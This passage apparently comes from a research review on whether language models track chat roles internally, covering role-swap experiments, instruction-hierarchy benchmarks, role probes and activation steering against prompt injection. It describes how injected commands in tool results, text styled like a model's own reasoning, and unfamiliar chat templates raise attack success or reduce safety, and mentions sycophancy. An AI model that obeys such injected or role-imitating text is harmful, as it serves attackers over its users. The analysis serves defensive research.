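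The sizes of these effects are also unstable. With only 30 problems, each one accounts for 3.3 percentage points. When Chen and colleagues reran two of the conditions in a later batch, the baseline was 30 per cent instead of 17, and the memory block was 80 instead of 70. They also reworded the request for an audit in five ways. The gain from the memory block ranged from 7 to 53 points, and the original wording gave the largest gain. In a smaller test with some randomness in the model's sampling, the gains were 29 points for the memory block, 18 for the user message and a non-significant 9 for the tool result. The memory block clearly has an effect, but 53 points is a high estimate of its size.

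### Naming an error and getting the answer right

Explicit correction is a strict measure, because a reply that silently recomputes 5 × 16 counts as a failure even if it reaches the right answer. This happened often. In the baseline, Qwen2.5-72B named the error in 17 per cent of the arithmetic problems but gave the right final answer to 77 per cent. Llama-3.3-70B named the error in 0 per cent and gave the right final answer to 70 per cent. No label significantly changed either model's final accuracy.

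Llama got fewer problems right in the condition where it named the error more often. It named the error in 3 per cent of problems and got 87 per cent right with the tool result, compared with 87 per cent and 57 per cent with the memory block. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that commits to a replacement value sometimes chooses a wrong one.

The labels therefore changed what the models wrote about the error much more than whether they could recover from it. Chen and colleagues argue that the model can check the claim but has no practised way of treating a passage in its own reasoning as separate and rejecting it. This explanation fits the finding that prompting Qwen to distrust its earlier reasoning produced explicit correction in at most 23 per cent of problems.

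A more ordinary explanation is also possible. People who spot a mistake in their own working tend to just write down the right figure, but they point out mistakes in other people's. Chat data must contain many replies that point out errors in a user's text. A model that had learned this convention would be responding to who made the claim, which is part of what a role means, though a fairly minor part. As the brackets show, the model can also be led to do this without any role marker.

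### Whose claims a model believes

Chen and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They took problems the models could solve, inserted a false claim and measured how often the final answer adopted it. Qwen2.5-72B adopted the claim in 83 per cent of arithmetic problems when the claim appeared among the model's own thoughts, but in at most 3 per cent when it appeared in a user message, a tool result or a memory block. Those low rates were no higher than the rate at which the model reached the same wrong answer on its own.

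The 83 per cent is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, where the same model got 77 per cent of final answers right when its thoughts included a wrong claim. Some of the discrepancy may arise because the problems came from different pools and the model was explicitly asked for an audit in the main experiment.

Models don't always favour their own text, however. In *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, Pan, Fan and colleagues (2026) found that most instruction-tuned models favour an assertion in a user message over a conflicting one in an assistant message. Chen and colleagues cite this paper and connect the preference with sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with the person they are talking to.

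The two results can be compatible if a model's trust in a role depends on the kind of claim, rather than being the same for every claim. A model can check a multiplication itself, so it has no reason to take a user's word for it. It often can't check a user's claim about a particular thing, and the user may well know better. Also, each step in a model's reasoning normally builds on earlier calculations, while not every remark in an earlier assistant message is used this way. A model that had learned what the roles mean might reasonably show both patterns.

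A model with two unrelated habits might behave the same way. The distrust of external claims was easy to override, which favours the habit explanation. When Chen and colleagues kept the memory block and added an instruction to rely on it without checking, Qwen's adoption of the false claim rose from 3 to 70 per cent. The block had the system role in both cases, so the increase came from the added instruction.

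### Instructions that change places

Tests of authority usually put two incompatible instructions in different roles. In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) combined 100 everyday writing tasks with six pairs of conflicting requirements, such as answering in English versus French, or in at least 300 words versus under 50. They tested each pair both ways, with one requirement in the system message and the other in the user message, and used a program to check which one the reply met.

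When given a single requirement, the six models, all from 2024, met it 75 to 91 per cent of the time. When two requirements conflicted, the models followed only the system's requirement in 10 to 46 per cent of replies, averaged over several prompt designs. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did so least often and GPT-4o-mini most often, slightly ahead of the larger GPT-4o.

It is tempting to read such low scores as blindness to roles, but blindness would look different. Geng and colleagues define a priority ratio

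PAR = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

where R₁ is the share of replies that meet only the system's requirement and R₂ the share that meet only the user's. Suppose that a model simply prefers lower case to capitals. Swapping the two requirements then leaves its reply unchanged, and since each requirement is in the system message half the time, the ratio is 0.5. A ratio near 0 means that the model reliably follows the user message, so the swap changes its reply almost every time. Qwen did this in the language conflict, where it always followed the user's requirement. It could evidently tell the two messages apart by some cue and gave the wrong one priority.

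The models favored some requirements over conflicting ones wherever they were placed. To measure these preferences, Geng and colleagues put both requirements in the user message, in both orders, and compared how often the models followed each one. Many of the preferences were stronger than three to one. All six models preferred lower case, longer texts (ten sentences or more) and leaving out specified keywords. A strong enough preference can hide any effect of the role.

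Even a change in the reply can't be attributed to the role marker alone here, because the system message always came first and, in the basic version, the user's requirement was right next to the task. A model might follow the user's requirement because it came last or because it was part of the request it was answering. Laddha and colleagues' position tests suggest that order matters, since their Qwen 3 models usually followed the later message.

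In a further test, Geng and colleagues labelled two requirements "Constraint 1" and "Constraint 2" and told the models in words to prefer the one with priority. Most of the models could then rank the two.

| Model | System role alone | Ranking stated in system message | Ranking stated in user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14% | 76% | 80% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20% | 77% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 71% | 75% |
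| Qwen2.5-7B | 10% | 39% | 54% |

The scores are the share of replies that met only the requirement with priority. The ranking worked at least as well in the user message as in the system message, so its effect did not depend on the authority of the system role. The models could therefore detect and resolve the conflict, but the system role did not give them a reason to prefer one side.

In *IHEval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tried stating the ranking in terms of roles instead. Their benchmark has 3,538 examples across nine tasks. It adds a conflicting instruction in a lower-ranking role rather than exchanging two instructions, so it measures how well models keep following the higher-ranking instruction. GPT-4o's average score fell from 92 per cent, when everything was in a single user message, to 70 per cent when the instructions conflicted. Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 92 to 14 per cent.

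The researchers then opened the system message with a paragraph that ranked system messages above user messages, and user messages above conversation history and tool results. This raised Llama's average only from 14 to 17 per cent, and GPT-4o did slightly worse on task execution, safety and tool use. The same Llama model had risen from 14 to 76 per cent when Geng and colleagues ranked the labelled constraints.

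The two studies use different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, the results are what one would expect from a model that can follow "prefer Constraint 1" because the words "Constraint 1" appear in its input, but can't reliably connect the phrase "system message" with the text between the system markers. The conflicts in IHEval, some of which involve deliberate attacks, may also be harder to resolve correctly.

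Zhang and colleagues also gave the models instructions that did not conflict, either merged into one user message or spread over the proper roles. For GPT-4o the difference was about one point. For Llama-3.1-70B, spreading the instructions over roles lowered the average from 92 to 79 per cent, and the score on one tool-use task from 89 to 20. So the roles did affect Llama's behaviour, but they made its performance worse.

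When instructions did conflict, the models' results depended a good deal on tone and also on timing, though neither affects an instruction's rank under the hierarchy. In tasks that required generating text, the models averaged 10 per cent when the high-priority instruction was mild and the conflicting one strict, and 51 per cent when the strictness was reversed. In the multi-turn task, they followed the system message 60 per cent of the time when only an earlier turn conflicted with it, and 18 per cent when the current user message did too.

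### Models from 2026

Few of the models in these studies are current, and conflict handling has improved a great deal since. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tests how models handle conflicts between instructions of different rank. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7 score above 90 per cent on most of its measures. On one group of three measures, GPT-4o scores between 59 and 66 per cent, and GLM 5, a newer model, scores between 61 and 83 per cent.

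The finding that the system message usually loses therefore no longer holds for the strongest models, although some recent models haven't improved. It is unclear whether the improved models rely on the markers. Developers now train on conflicts of this kind, and Wang and colleagues' pilot showed that such training can produce a near-perfect security score while removing the effect that changing the role used to have. A good score means that the right instruction wins, but finding out why would require giving the same instruction each role in turn and varying its position independently, on a current model.

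Newer models may also have less trouble correcting their own errors. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 had little or nothing to gain from relabelling, and Chen and colleagues tested no model released in 2026. If a current model identifies every error regardless of the role it appears under, their test cannot show whether the model distinguishes the roles.

### Missing, borrowed and renamed markers

A more drastic test keeps the words of a request the same and changes the markers around it. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five open chat models the same requests in four formats. The first was the model's full chat template. The second kept the template's layout and role names but replaced its special tokens with invented strings. The third used only the plain words "user" and "assistant", and the fourth was the request with no structure around it.

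They repeatedly asked models for stories, news items or book titles and measured how much the replies varied. Chat models tend to give much the same answer each time, so low variety is a rough sign that the model has switched to its assistant style. On one story task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.19 for variety with the full template and 0.38 with the bare request. Variety was lower with the full template in most comparisons, but a few were reversed, including Qwen2.5's on news items.

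Invented markers and plain role words recovered only part of the lost variety. The models evidently didn't need the genuine special tokens to start behaving like an assistant, and a recognisable dialogue layout was enough to produce much of the effect. This agrees with Edelman and colleagues' toy models, which treated imitation markers as real. Authority may not be as easy to imitate, because a model could learn that a reply follows a layout ending with the word "assistant" without learning that one speaker outranks another.

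Training experiments also suggest that the choice of markers matters less than having some. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) examines whether models can still read text that is split into tokens in an unusual way, an ability that instruction tuning strengthens. Models kept this ability when the words "Question" and "Answer" replaced the chat template in both training and testing. With no template, the model's output became incoherent and its spelling score fell from 0.79 to 0.07, possibly because nothing showed where the instruction ended and the reply should begin. Putting the chat template around ordinary pretraining-style text also gave a low score, 0.18, so the model needed examples of requests with answers as well as a boundary between them.

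Yun and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned one model with several formats. Results on mathematics and instruction-following tests depended more on whether the format in use matched the one in training than on which format it was. This is compatible with models learning what the markers mean, since markers are conventions, but it shows that the behaviour can be tied to a particular convention. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) reports that most of the seven-billion-parameter models it tested, with the exception of Mistral, produced more harmful output under a template designed for a different model. The effect of their safety training apparently depended partly on the familiar layout.

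*Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested which part of the chat template was responsible for the loss of safety in distilled models, which had learned from another model's outputs in chat format. The models received harmful requests with the role tags, the boundary tokens, or the whole template removed. They were less safe than the models they started from under several of these conditions, especially without the boundary tokens. The effect of removing role tags varied by model, and no single component accounted for the loss of safety.

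Removing a template affects many things at once, so the resulting changes in behavior are also hard to interpret. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) compares six models' accuracy on the same mathematics prompts with and without the chat template. All six were less accurate with the template. *As a Language Model* (2026) finds that turning the template on or off changes how a model speaks about itself, and cites earlier work by Cuconasu and colleagues (2024) in which it changed how far models trusted retrieved documents. The effects on self-description and trust could well involve an idea of who is speaking. But arithmetic doesn't depend on who asks, so the loss of accuracy must come from something else that the template changes. A drop in safety when the template is missing or unfamiliar might also have a cause unrelated to who is speaking.

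### Missed or ignored

If changing the role changes the reply, the role marker, or something that changed with it, must have reached the part of the network that produces the reply. If the reply stays the same, the model may have failed to detect the new role, or detected it without using it in the reply, an ambiguity that Ye and colleagues describe. A swap test can't distinguish these two cases because it records only the reply.

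A null result also depends on which feature of the reply the researcher records. On arithmetic problems, explicit corrections alone would suggest that the calculator result had little effect on Llama-3.3-70B, since their rate rose only from 0 to 3 per cent. In the same condition, its final answers went from 70 to 87 per cent correct. That difference isn't significant with 30 problems, but it shows how a model could respond to a role in a way the chosen measure misses.

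Geng and colleagues counted how often a model remarked, without being asked, on the conflict between the system's and the user's requirements. GPT-4o did so in 12 per cent of its replies. About half of those replies met the system's requirement, fewer than 1 per cent met only the user's, and the rest met neither. GPT-4o therefore seems to know that the system outranks the user and to apply that ranking once it has noticed a conflict. Llama-3.1-70B remarked on the conflict in 20 per cent of its replies, and then followed the user slightly more often than the system. Those failures can't be explained by a failure to notice the conflict. The model may have known which instruction came from the system and disregarded this, or it may never have registered it.

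*Who is In Charge?* applies linear probes to a model's internal states during conflicts like those of Geng and colleagues. Signals of a conflict appear early in processing, even when the reply then disregards the hierarchy. The paper concludes that the model detects the conflict but has no stable rule for preferring the system's instruction. This suggests that the model ignores the conflict rather than missing it, but it doesn't show that the model registers which instruction came from the system. A request for capitals and a request for lower case contradict each other whoever makes them, so a model can detect the contradiction from the words alone.

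## Probes that read roles from a model's internal states

Researchers need a probe for the role itself to find out whether a model registers who gave an instruction. Ye and colleagues built such probes for four open models and used them to argue for role confusion, the view that a model infers who is speaking from the style of the text. They conclude that when the style and the role markers disagree, the model relies on the style.

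### Training a probe on text with no role of its own

A probe fitted on real chats could identify roles from writing style, so Ye and colleagues fitted theirs on the same web text placed in each of five roles (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). They used 250 passages of 1,024 tokens each. They excluded the marker tokens' internal states from the classifier's input, so it had to rely on how the markers affected the states of the words that followed.

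The researchers also controlled for position. Many models nest reasoning inside the assistant message, so the final answer always comes later in the sequence, after a reasoning passage. For these models, the researchers filled the reasoning passage with random text of varying length and discarded that text's internal states. They added matching filler at the start of the sequences for the other roles.

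The resulting scores are probabilities. For a token t with internal state hₜ,

CoTness(t) = p(reasoning | hₜ)

where "CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for reasoning text. Userness, Assistantness, Toolness and Systemness are the corresponding probabilities for the other roles. The scores for one token add up to 100 per cent, so a probe can't answer "none of these", even for text with no markers at all. Ye and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and mostly report results from the middle of the network.

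The researchers accepted a probe only if it was accurate on web passages outside its training set and could also identify the roles in real, correctly marked conversations, even though its training data contained no conversations. The second check is a sensible way to catch probes that work only on artificial data. But in a real conversation the markers and the style indicate the same role, so a probe that responds to both will pass more easily than one that responds to markers alone. If any probes failed, this selection would have favoured those sensitive to style.

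### One conversation with three sets of markers

Ye and colleagues began with a short conversation in which someone asks gpt-oss-20b how to grow tomatoes. The conversation has two user messages, each followed by the model's reasoning and answer. They ran it through the model with its correct markers, then without markers, and then with one pair of user markers around the whole text.

| Text and score | Correct markers | No markers | All marked as user text |
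|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Assistant answers, Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| User messages, Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |

With correct markers, the probe separated the roles well. Reasoning averaged 85 per cent CoTness, compared with 3 per cent for user messages and 5 per cent for answers. The signal it detected on web pages evidently carried over to dialogue.

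Removing the markers hardly changed the scores, although it should have made them uninformative if the probe responded only to the markers' effect. With user markers around everything, the reasoning still scored 85 per cent CoTness and only 2 per cent Userness. Ye and colleagues infer that the network has a single feature meaning roughly "this is my reasoning", and that both the reasoning markers and a reasoning-like style activate it, with style having the stronger effect.

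Some of what they call style is closer to formatting, though. In this model's template, reasoning starts immediately after a marker, so its first word has no space before it. The tokenizer assigns different tokens to a word with and without a leading space, and one common opening word raised CoTness strongly only when it had no space. This cue can remain after someone deletes the markers, so the condition without markers may not have been entirely free of formatting, although the effect is small in a long passage.

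### User text inside a tool result

One conversation can't support a general claim, so Ye and colleagues repeated the test on four models, using 200 conversations from two public collections. They kept the human messages and had each model write its own replies, because a model might not recognise the style of another model's answers. They then put each conversation inside tool markers, as would happen if an agent read a web page containing text that sounded like its user.

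| Model | Userness, marked as user | Userness, marked as tool | Toolness, marked as user | Toolness, marked as tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 4.1% | 19.5% |

The user's messages kept 76 to 88 per cent Userness under tool markers, whereas Userness would have fallen to about zero if the markers alone determined the score. The assistant's answers were even less affected, keeping 85 to 98 per cent Assistantness.

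The markers did have some effect. Toolness rose in all four models, by 6 to 15 percentage points for user messages. These changes are small, but all are in the direction expected if the network had detected the tool marker.

From the early layers onwards, the scores under tool markers stay close to those under correct markers, and the tool markers don't become the main influence on the scores at any depth. This doesn't support the possibility that the network relies on style at first and uses the markers to distinguish sources only in its later layers.

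However, when Ye and colleagues ran the conversations without markers, the scores often fell between those for correct markers and those for tool markers, as one would expect if each marker pushed the state slightly towards its own role. They describe the markers as "weak offsets" to the effect of style, which seems right. In the same discussion, they write that the marker's influence vanishes, which is too strong if the offset is still visible.

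### System text and position

Style did not help in the same way with the system role. Ye and colleagues tested this on gpt-oss-20b with the model's standard system prompt. They removed the markers from 200 conversations and shuffled the turns so that no kind of text was tied to a particular position. They then inserted the system prompt, with its correct markers, either at the start or 100 tokens into the sequence.

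When the system prompt came at token 100, the unlabelled text at the start had a Systemness of nearly 100 per cent, and the score fell almost steadily from there. The system prompt itself scored about 5 per cent, much like the text just before it, even though it had the correct markers and the usual wording of a system prompt. Wang and colleagues produced a start-of-text shortcut by fine-tuning small models, and this result is a counterpart to it in the internal states of a released model.

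The probe's training passages stood at the same positions in every role, so the probe can't have learned to associate the system role with early positions. The association must come from the model. It is less clear that this is a mistake, because the system prompt always comes first in gpt-oss conversations, including those used in training. A system prompt that follows 100 tokens of unlabelled dialogue is probably unlike anything the model has seen, and the experiment shows what the model relies on in that case.

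Ye and colleagues also use this result to explain why instructions near the end of a long system prompt have less effect: the model doesn't represent the later tokens as system text. That's plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. Systemness did fall after a prompt at the start, but the text that followed was ordinary conversation, which should score low. A better test would use system prompts of different lengths, with all the other markers in place, and measure Systemness at the end of each. Ye and colleagues also note that training on system prompts varies widely between models, and leave other models to future work.

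### Does the boundary exist?

Ye and colleagues conclude from these results that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", the space of internal states. This claim has received little detailed published criticism. The security writer Bruce Schneier gave a milder summary in his blog post *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection* (2026), writing that models learn to recognise the style of text in different roles, "and not just the tags". His wording fits the data better, though he did not test the claim.

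The probes themselves are evidence against the strong version, because they can be trained only if role markers leave a detectable trace in the model's states on neutral text. If a recipe marked as user text produced the same states as the same recipe marked as tool text, no classifier could tell them apart, and the probes would have failed their accuracy check. So the boundary does exist in latent space, at least for text without a style typical of a particular role.

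The remaining question is whether the trace survives when the style is strong. The probe's scores can't answer this, because of how it combines the two influences. The relative odds that it gives to two roles are

log [p(user | h) / p(tool | h)] = (w_user − w_tool) · h + (b_user − b_tool)

Suppose the marker adds a vector m to the state and the style adds a vector s. The probe's output then depends only on the sum of their contributions. If the style contributes much more than the marker, the output will favour the user role whatever the marker is, even if m is fully present in the state.

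Converting odds to probabilities also makes the marker's effect look smaller than it is. If only two roles are possible and style alone gives odds of 50 to 1 in favour of the user, Userness is 98 per cent. If a tool marker cuts these odds to 10 to 1, Userness is still 91 per cent, so a fivefold change in the odds appears as a drop of seven percentage points.

A simplified two-dimensional example shows how a probe could miss the marker. Suppose that switching the marker from tool to user moves the state by (1, 0), while a user-like style moves it by (3, 3). On web text without that style, a probe can separate the roles with the weights (1, 0). In real chats, this probe's output rises by 1 for the marker and by 3 for the style, so the style appears to matter more. But the output of a probe with the weights (1, −1) rises by 1 for the marker and by 0 for the style, so it would identify the marker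 correctly in every chat.

Training a probe on identical passages in every role prevents it from learning roles through style, but the probe can still be sensitive to style. Web text contains little that sounds like a chat, so training on it does little to steer the probe toward weights that cancel out chat style.

Ye and colleagues acknowledge something like this in a footnote. They write in the main text that markers and style activate the same internal feature, and add in the footnote that they are the same "up to overlapping linear projections". In the example above, the marker and the style overlap in this sense, but they are still different vectors, and another classifier can separate them. The footnote therefore greatly qualifies the claim that the model has no separate representation of "marked as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning".

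They have a good reply to part of this. User-like text scored as user text and assistant-like text as assistant text in all four models, and reasoning-like text scored as reasoning in gpt-oss-20b. If the overlap were an accident, there would be no reason for each style to resemble its own role, and reasoning-like text might just as easily have scored high on Toolness. The match is strong evidence that markers and style share some internal signal about who is speaking, but it doesn't show that this signal is the only record of the role.

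To test the claim that the boundary disappears, a researcher could train a probe on real chat text in which every style appears under every marker. If that probe couldn't recover the marker, the claim would be much stronger, although a linear probe could still miss a nonlinear signal. Ye and colleagues report no such probe. They list linearity as a limitation, and argue that their probes capture something real because markers, style and plain statements about the speaker all change the same score, which predicts behaviour.

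Other experiments suggest that a probe trained on mixed styles and markers would succeed at least partly. When Chen, Su and colleagues put the same wrong claim in a different role, Llama-3.3-70B corrected it at a different rate, though a boundary alone may explain some of the difference. Edelman and colleagues' Qwen model named the wrong source for every passage with misleading content, as role confusion predicts, but named the right source every time after fine-tuning. Information about the source was presumably already easy to access, unless the fine-tuning created it.

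The scores are also ambiguous. In both of the tests with false markers, an entire conversation sits inside one message. People paste transcripts into chats, and a model reading one needs to track which lines are the user's and which are the assistant's. High Userness could therefore mean that a user is speaking in the passage, rather than that the model's own user is asking it to do something. The probe can't distinguish these, because none of its training sequences contrasted a speaker inside the passage with the speaker the markers gave. Only the model's behaviour can show whether it gives high-scoring text any authority.

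### Do the scores predict what the model does?

Ye and colleagues first tested this on ordinary conflicts, using 160 of Geng and colleagues' prompts, in which the system and user messages contain incompatible requirements. They measured the ratio of Systemness to Userness before gpt-oss-20b began its reply and used it to predict whether the model would follow the user's requirement over the system message's.

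The role scores predicted whether the user's requirement won with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens and 0.60 for the average size of the internal states. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the user's requirement won scores higher than a randomly chosen case in which it did not, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

This is moderate evidence that role scores are related to obedience, but the comparison lacks an important baseline, so we can't tell how much the scores add. Geng and colleagues found that models follow some requirements much more often than others wherever they appear, such as lower case rather than capitals. A predictor given only the two conflicting requirements might therefore do as well as the role scores.

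Most of the evidence on behaviour comes from attacks in which text in a low-authority message imitates a higher-authority role. Ye and colleagues sorted these attacks by role score, which they measured before the model replied. All of these measurements are from gpt-oss-20b.

| Set of attempts | Score | Success, lowest score group | Success, highest score group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 626 harmful requests in user messages | CoTness | 9% | 90% |
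| 1,000 commands in tool results | Userness | 2% | 70% |

In both sets, success rose almost steadily between the two extremes. The differences are large, and the score comes from the input alone, but it isn't obvious that the internal role causes the success.

The 626 attempts are 313 passages, each in two versions that make the same argument, one in the style of the model's reasoning and one in ordinary prose. The styled versions averaged 79 per cent CoTness, higher than the model's genuine reasoning at 68 per cent. The plain versions averaged 29 per cent CoTness and 63 per cent Userness. So when the style was less distinctive, the model mostly represented the text as user text, in line with its markers, although ordinary prose may also just sound more like a user.

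Because the two groups are so different, a steep rise in success could come entirely from the difference between styled and plain text. Charles Ye, one of the researchers, later acknowledged in a forum exchange about an outside analysis of the probes that CoTness doesn't predict success well among texts of the same style. Ye, who posts as charlescye, attributes this to too little variation in CoTness within each style. He also accepts that rewriting a passage changes many things at once, which makes other explanations hard to rule out.

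The researchers also made versions of the passages with only some aspects of the style removed. Across the six versions, from fully styled to fully plain, average CoTness fell from 79 to 20 per cent and success fell from 61 to 10 per cent. The versions came in the same order on both measures, apart from one tie in success, so the relationship between CoTness and success doesn't depend only on the two extremes. But each step also changed the text, which could have affected success in some way other than through CoTness.

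The 1,000 attempts in tool results give cleaner evidence because the command was always the same. Only the surrounding text varied, in 212 versions, and the researchers measured Userness on the command alone. In a regression that controlled for the role the surrounding text claimed for the command, a rise of ten percentage points in Userness multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8, so the score adds information beyond the claimed role.

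Ye's causal argument relies on this experiment. He compares it to instrumental variables in economics, where researchers who can't manipulate a cause directly use something else that shifts it. Here the surrounding text shifts the internal role, and success changes with it. Success can't have caused the score, because the score came first. A hidden common cause would have to vary with the real role markers when the content is constant, respond to claims about the speaker, and influence whether the model complies. Ye argues that anything with all three properties is the role itself or part of it.

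The weak point is the assumption, which every instrumental-variable argument needs, that the instrument affects the outcome only through the proposed cause. A sentence around a command can change how the model understands the command, how much the command stands out from the page, or how complete the request seems. Any of these could affect compliance independently of the internal role. Some could also raise Userness as a side effect, because the probe adds up everything that points in its direction. A hidden cause could therefore produce the correlation without being part of the role, as long as it overlaps with the direction that the probe measures.

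The usual way to deal with this is steering, which changes the internal signal directly and leaves the text alone. In the same exchange, charlescye wrote that the team had some promising steering results, but that they weren't robust and the team didn't pursue them much further. He regards the probe's directions as downstream measurements of the role, not as the signal the network uses. This is compatible with role confusion causing the attacks to succeed, but it means the probes alone can't establish that it does.

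### A comparison on two newer models

The closest thing to an independent test is *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, which Gupta and Tembey of the security vendor Operant AI published in October 2026. They adapted the role probes to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B and compared them with four other ways of detecting prompt injection from internal signals. For each model, they used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless texts, and language-model judges decided whether each attack had succeeded.

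The researchers put the trusted task and the outside text in the same user message, so both had the same role marker. The role probe measured the outside text's Systemness, not its Userness. Any difference in Systemness between an attack and a harmless text therefore came from the content. The study thus tests whether text that a model represents as more system-like is also more likely to control its reply.

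The scores below are AUROCs for separating attacks from harmless texts, with successful and unsuccessful attacks measured separately.

| What the method measures | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemness of the outside text | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention to the outside text instead of the task | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
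| Exposure to an injection, just before the reply | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Presence of an injection, at the end of the prompt | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Concepts related to attacks | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

Systemness separated successful attacks from harmless text better than it separated unsuccessful attacks from harmless text, as expected if role confusion helps attacks succeed. The difference was 0.19 on Qwen but only about 0.05 on Gemma. The two methods designed to detect attacks or attack-related concepts separated unsuccessful attacks better, presumably because a model can more easily reject an attack it recognises. This contrast makes it unlikely that the role probe was just detecting suspicious wording.

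But the attention measure, which does not use roles, did better than Systemness on successful attacks in both models. It records how much the end of the prompt draws on the outside text compared with the trusted task. A model has to use the outside text to follow an instruction injected there, so this is close to measuring the outcome itself. Systemness might predict success because it contributes to the outside text's influence, or because both reflect how forceful the instruction is.

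Gupta and Tembey's comparison is harder to interpret because they replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that had succeeded. These account for 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen and 234 of the 569 on Gemma. The strengthened versions present the embedded instruction as more authoritative, which could independently raise Systemness and the chance of success. Gupta and Tembey say that differences in wording, length, source or type of attack may also explain their results, and they call their version of the role probe exploratory. They also cite a study in which length, position or visual appearance could account for a probe's AUROC of 0.998.

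Dong and colleagues (2026) also examined 634 steps in which a Qwen3-8B agent encountered an injection and a probe of its internal states flagged it. In 47 per cent of these steps, the agent's output explicitly identified the risk, but the agent took no defensive action. Some of these remarks may have been about the requested action rather than its source. Even so, a model that has identified a passage as risky has probably not simply mistaken it for an ordinary request from its user, so role confusion is unlikely to explain every failure.

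## Whether changing the internal role signal changes behaviour

A model may not use a role signal that a probe can detect, so researchers have to change the signal and see whether behaviour changes. Ye and colleagues' steering results weren't robust, so the evidence comes from other groups. Most of these groups changed something slightly different from the role that a marker indicates.

### The same command, to execute or to summarise

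Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, tested reading and editing on the same models. They wrote 60 commands, such as "Calculate 24 plus 76", and put each one in user messages that asked the model either to execute it or to summarise it as a note. Each command appeared with and without quotation marks, and the request around it had six phrasings, which made 1,440 prompts for each model.

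They fitted probes to the internal state at the last token before the reply. In the strictest test, quotation marks appeared with one task in training and the other in testing, so a probe that relied on them would have failed. The probes still distinguished the two uses of a command, with an AUROC of 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier given only seven surface features, including length, position and punctuation, scored 0.508, close to chance.

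Yu and colleagues call this distinction "source role", but every command was in a user message with the same role markers. Only the wording of the user's request determined whether the model should obey the command or treat it as data. The result shows that these models can distinguish commands they should obey from commands they should treat as data, which any model would need to do to resist prompt injection, but it doesn't show that they can make this distinction using role markers.

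The model may not need chat training to form an internal role signal. On a separate set of plain-text prompts, a probe scored 0.912 on the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B, which had no instruction tuning, and 0.948 on the chat version.

The probe may also have detected the upcoming task, something simpler than the status of the command. At the last token, the model is about to do a sum in one case and write a summary in the other, so its state presumably differs for that reason too. The seven surface features don't rule this out, because they don't include the words of the request.

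### Exchanging one component of the state

For editing, Yu and colleagues used the difference between the average state for commands to execute and the average state for commands to summarise, scaled to length 1. If this direction is d, the matrix P = d dᵀ picks out the part of a state that lies along it. They patched from a donor state hᴰ to a recipient state h in two ways, exchanging either only the component along d or everything except that component:

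h∥ = h + P(hᴰ − h) and h⊥ = h + (I − P)(hᴰ − h)

They applied these patches to 100 pairs of user requests, each pair containing one request for a weather report and one for a calculation. The model had to reply with the name of the right tool. The table gives the share of pairs in which a patch at the last token switched Qwen-2.5-7B's choice to the donor's tool.

| Layer | Whole state | Role component only | Everything else |
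|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 and 16 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

In layers 18 to 22, a single direction therefore had far more effect than the rest of the state. Yu and colleagues conclude that role becomes readable before the layers where edits along the role direction can redirect the model.

However, the early-layer results are weak evidence for a delay specific to the role signal. Replacing the whole state in those layers had no effect either, so replacing any single component could not have had much effect. Later layers probably retrieved the tool request again from earlier tokens, which the patch did not change.

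A more serious problem is that both prompts in each pair are user messages containing a request that the model should carry out, so they differ in the tool requested but not in role. If the direction carried only role information, the donor and recipient would have almost the same component along it, and swapping that component would have almost no effect. The large effect means that the direction also separates weather requests from calculations.

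Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested sensitivity along the direction, not a contrast in role alone. The overlap may have arisen because the direction came from states in which the model was about to write different things. By layer 18, the state at the last token may mostly represent the next word, such as a tool's name or the start of a summary. A cleaner experiment would use two prompts that differ only in whether the model should execute or summarise the same command, and check whether the patch makes the model call the tool.

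### From controlled prompts to attacks on agents

Yu and colleagues also edited states without a donor, reducing their component along a chosen direction whenever it exceeded the average for harmless prompts. On simple tool results with injected commands, an edit along the role direction lowered the success rate of attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B from 46 to 26 per cent, while accuracy on harmless tasks stayed at 100 per cent. This is closer to a test of the role signal, since a model that represents a passage less strongly as an instruction should follow it less often. But in the 1.5-billion-parameter version, the fall from 34 to 28 per cent was within sampling error.

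The effect on the larger model disappeared in more realistic conditions. AgentDojo is a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks with tools such as Slack and encounters injected commands. The table gives the success rate of attacks on each model across 240 Slack tasks.

| Edit | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 32.5% |
| Along the role direction | 33.8% | 31.6% |
| Along a random direction | 34.2% | 32.1% |
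| Along the direction from successful and failed Slack attacks | 21.2% | 19.5% |

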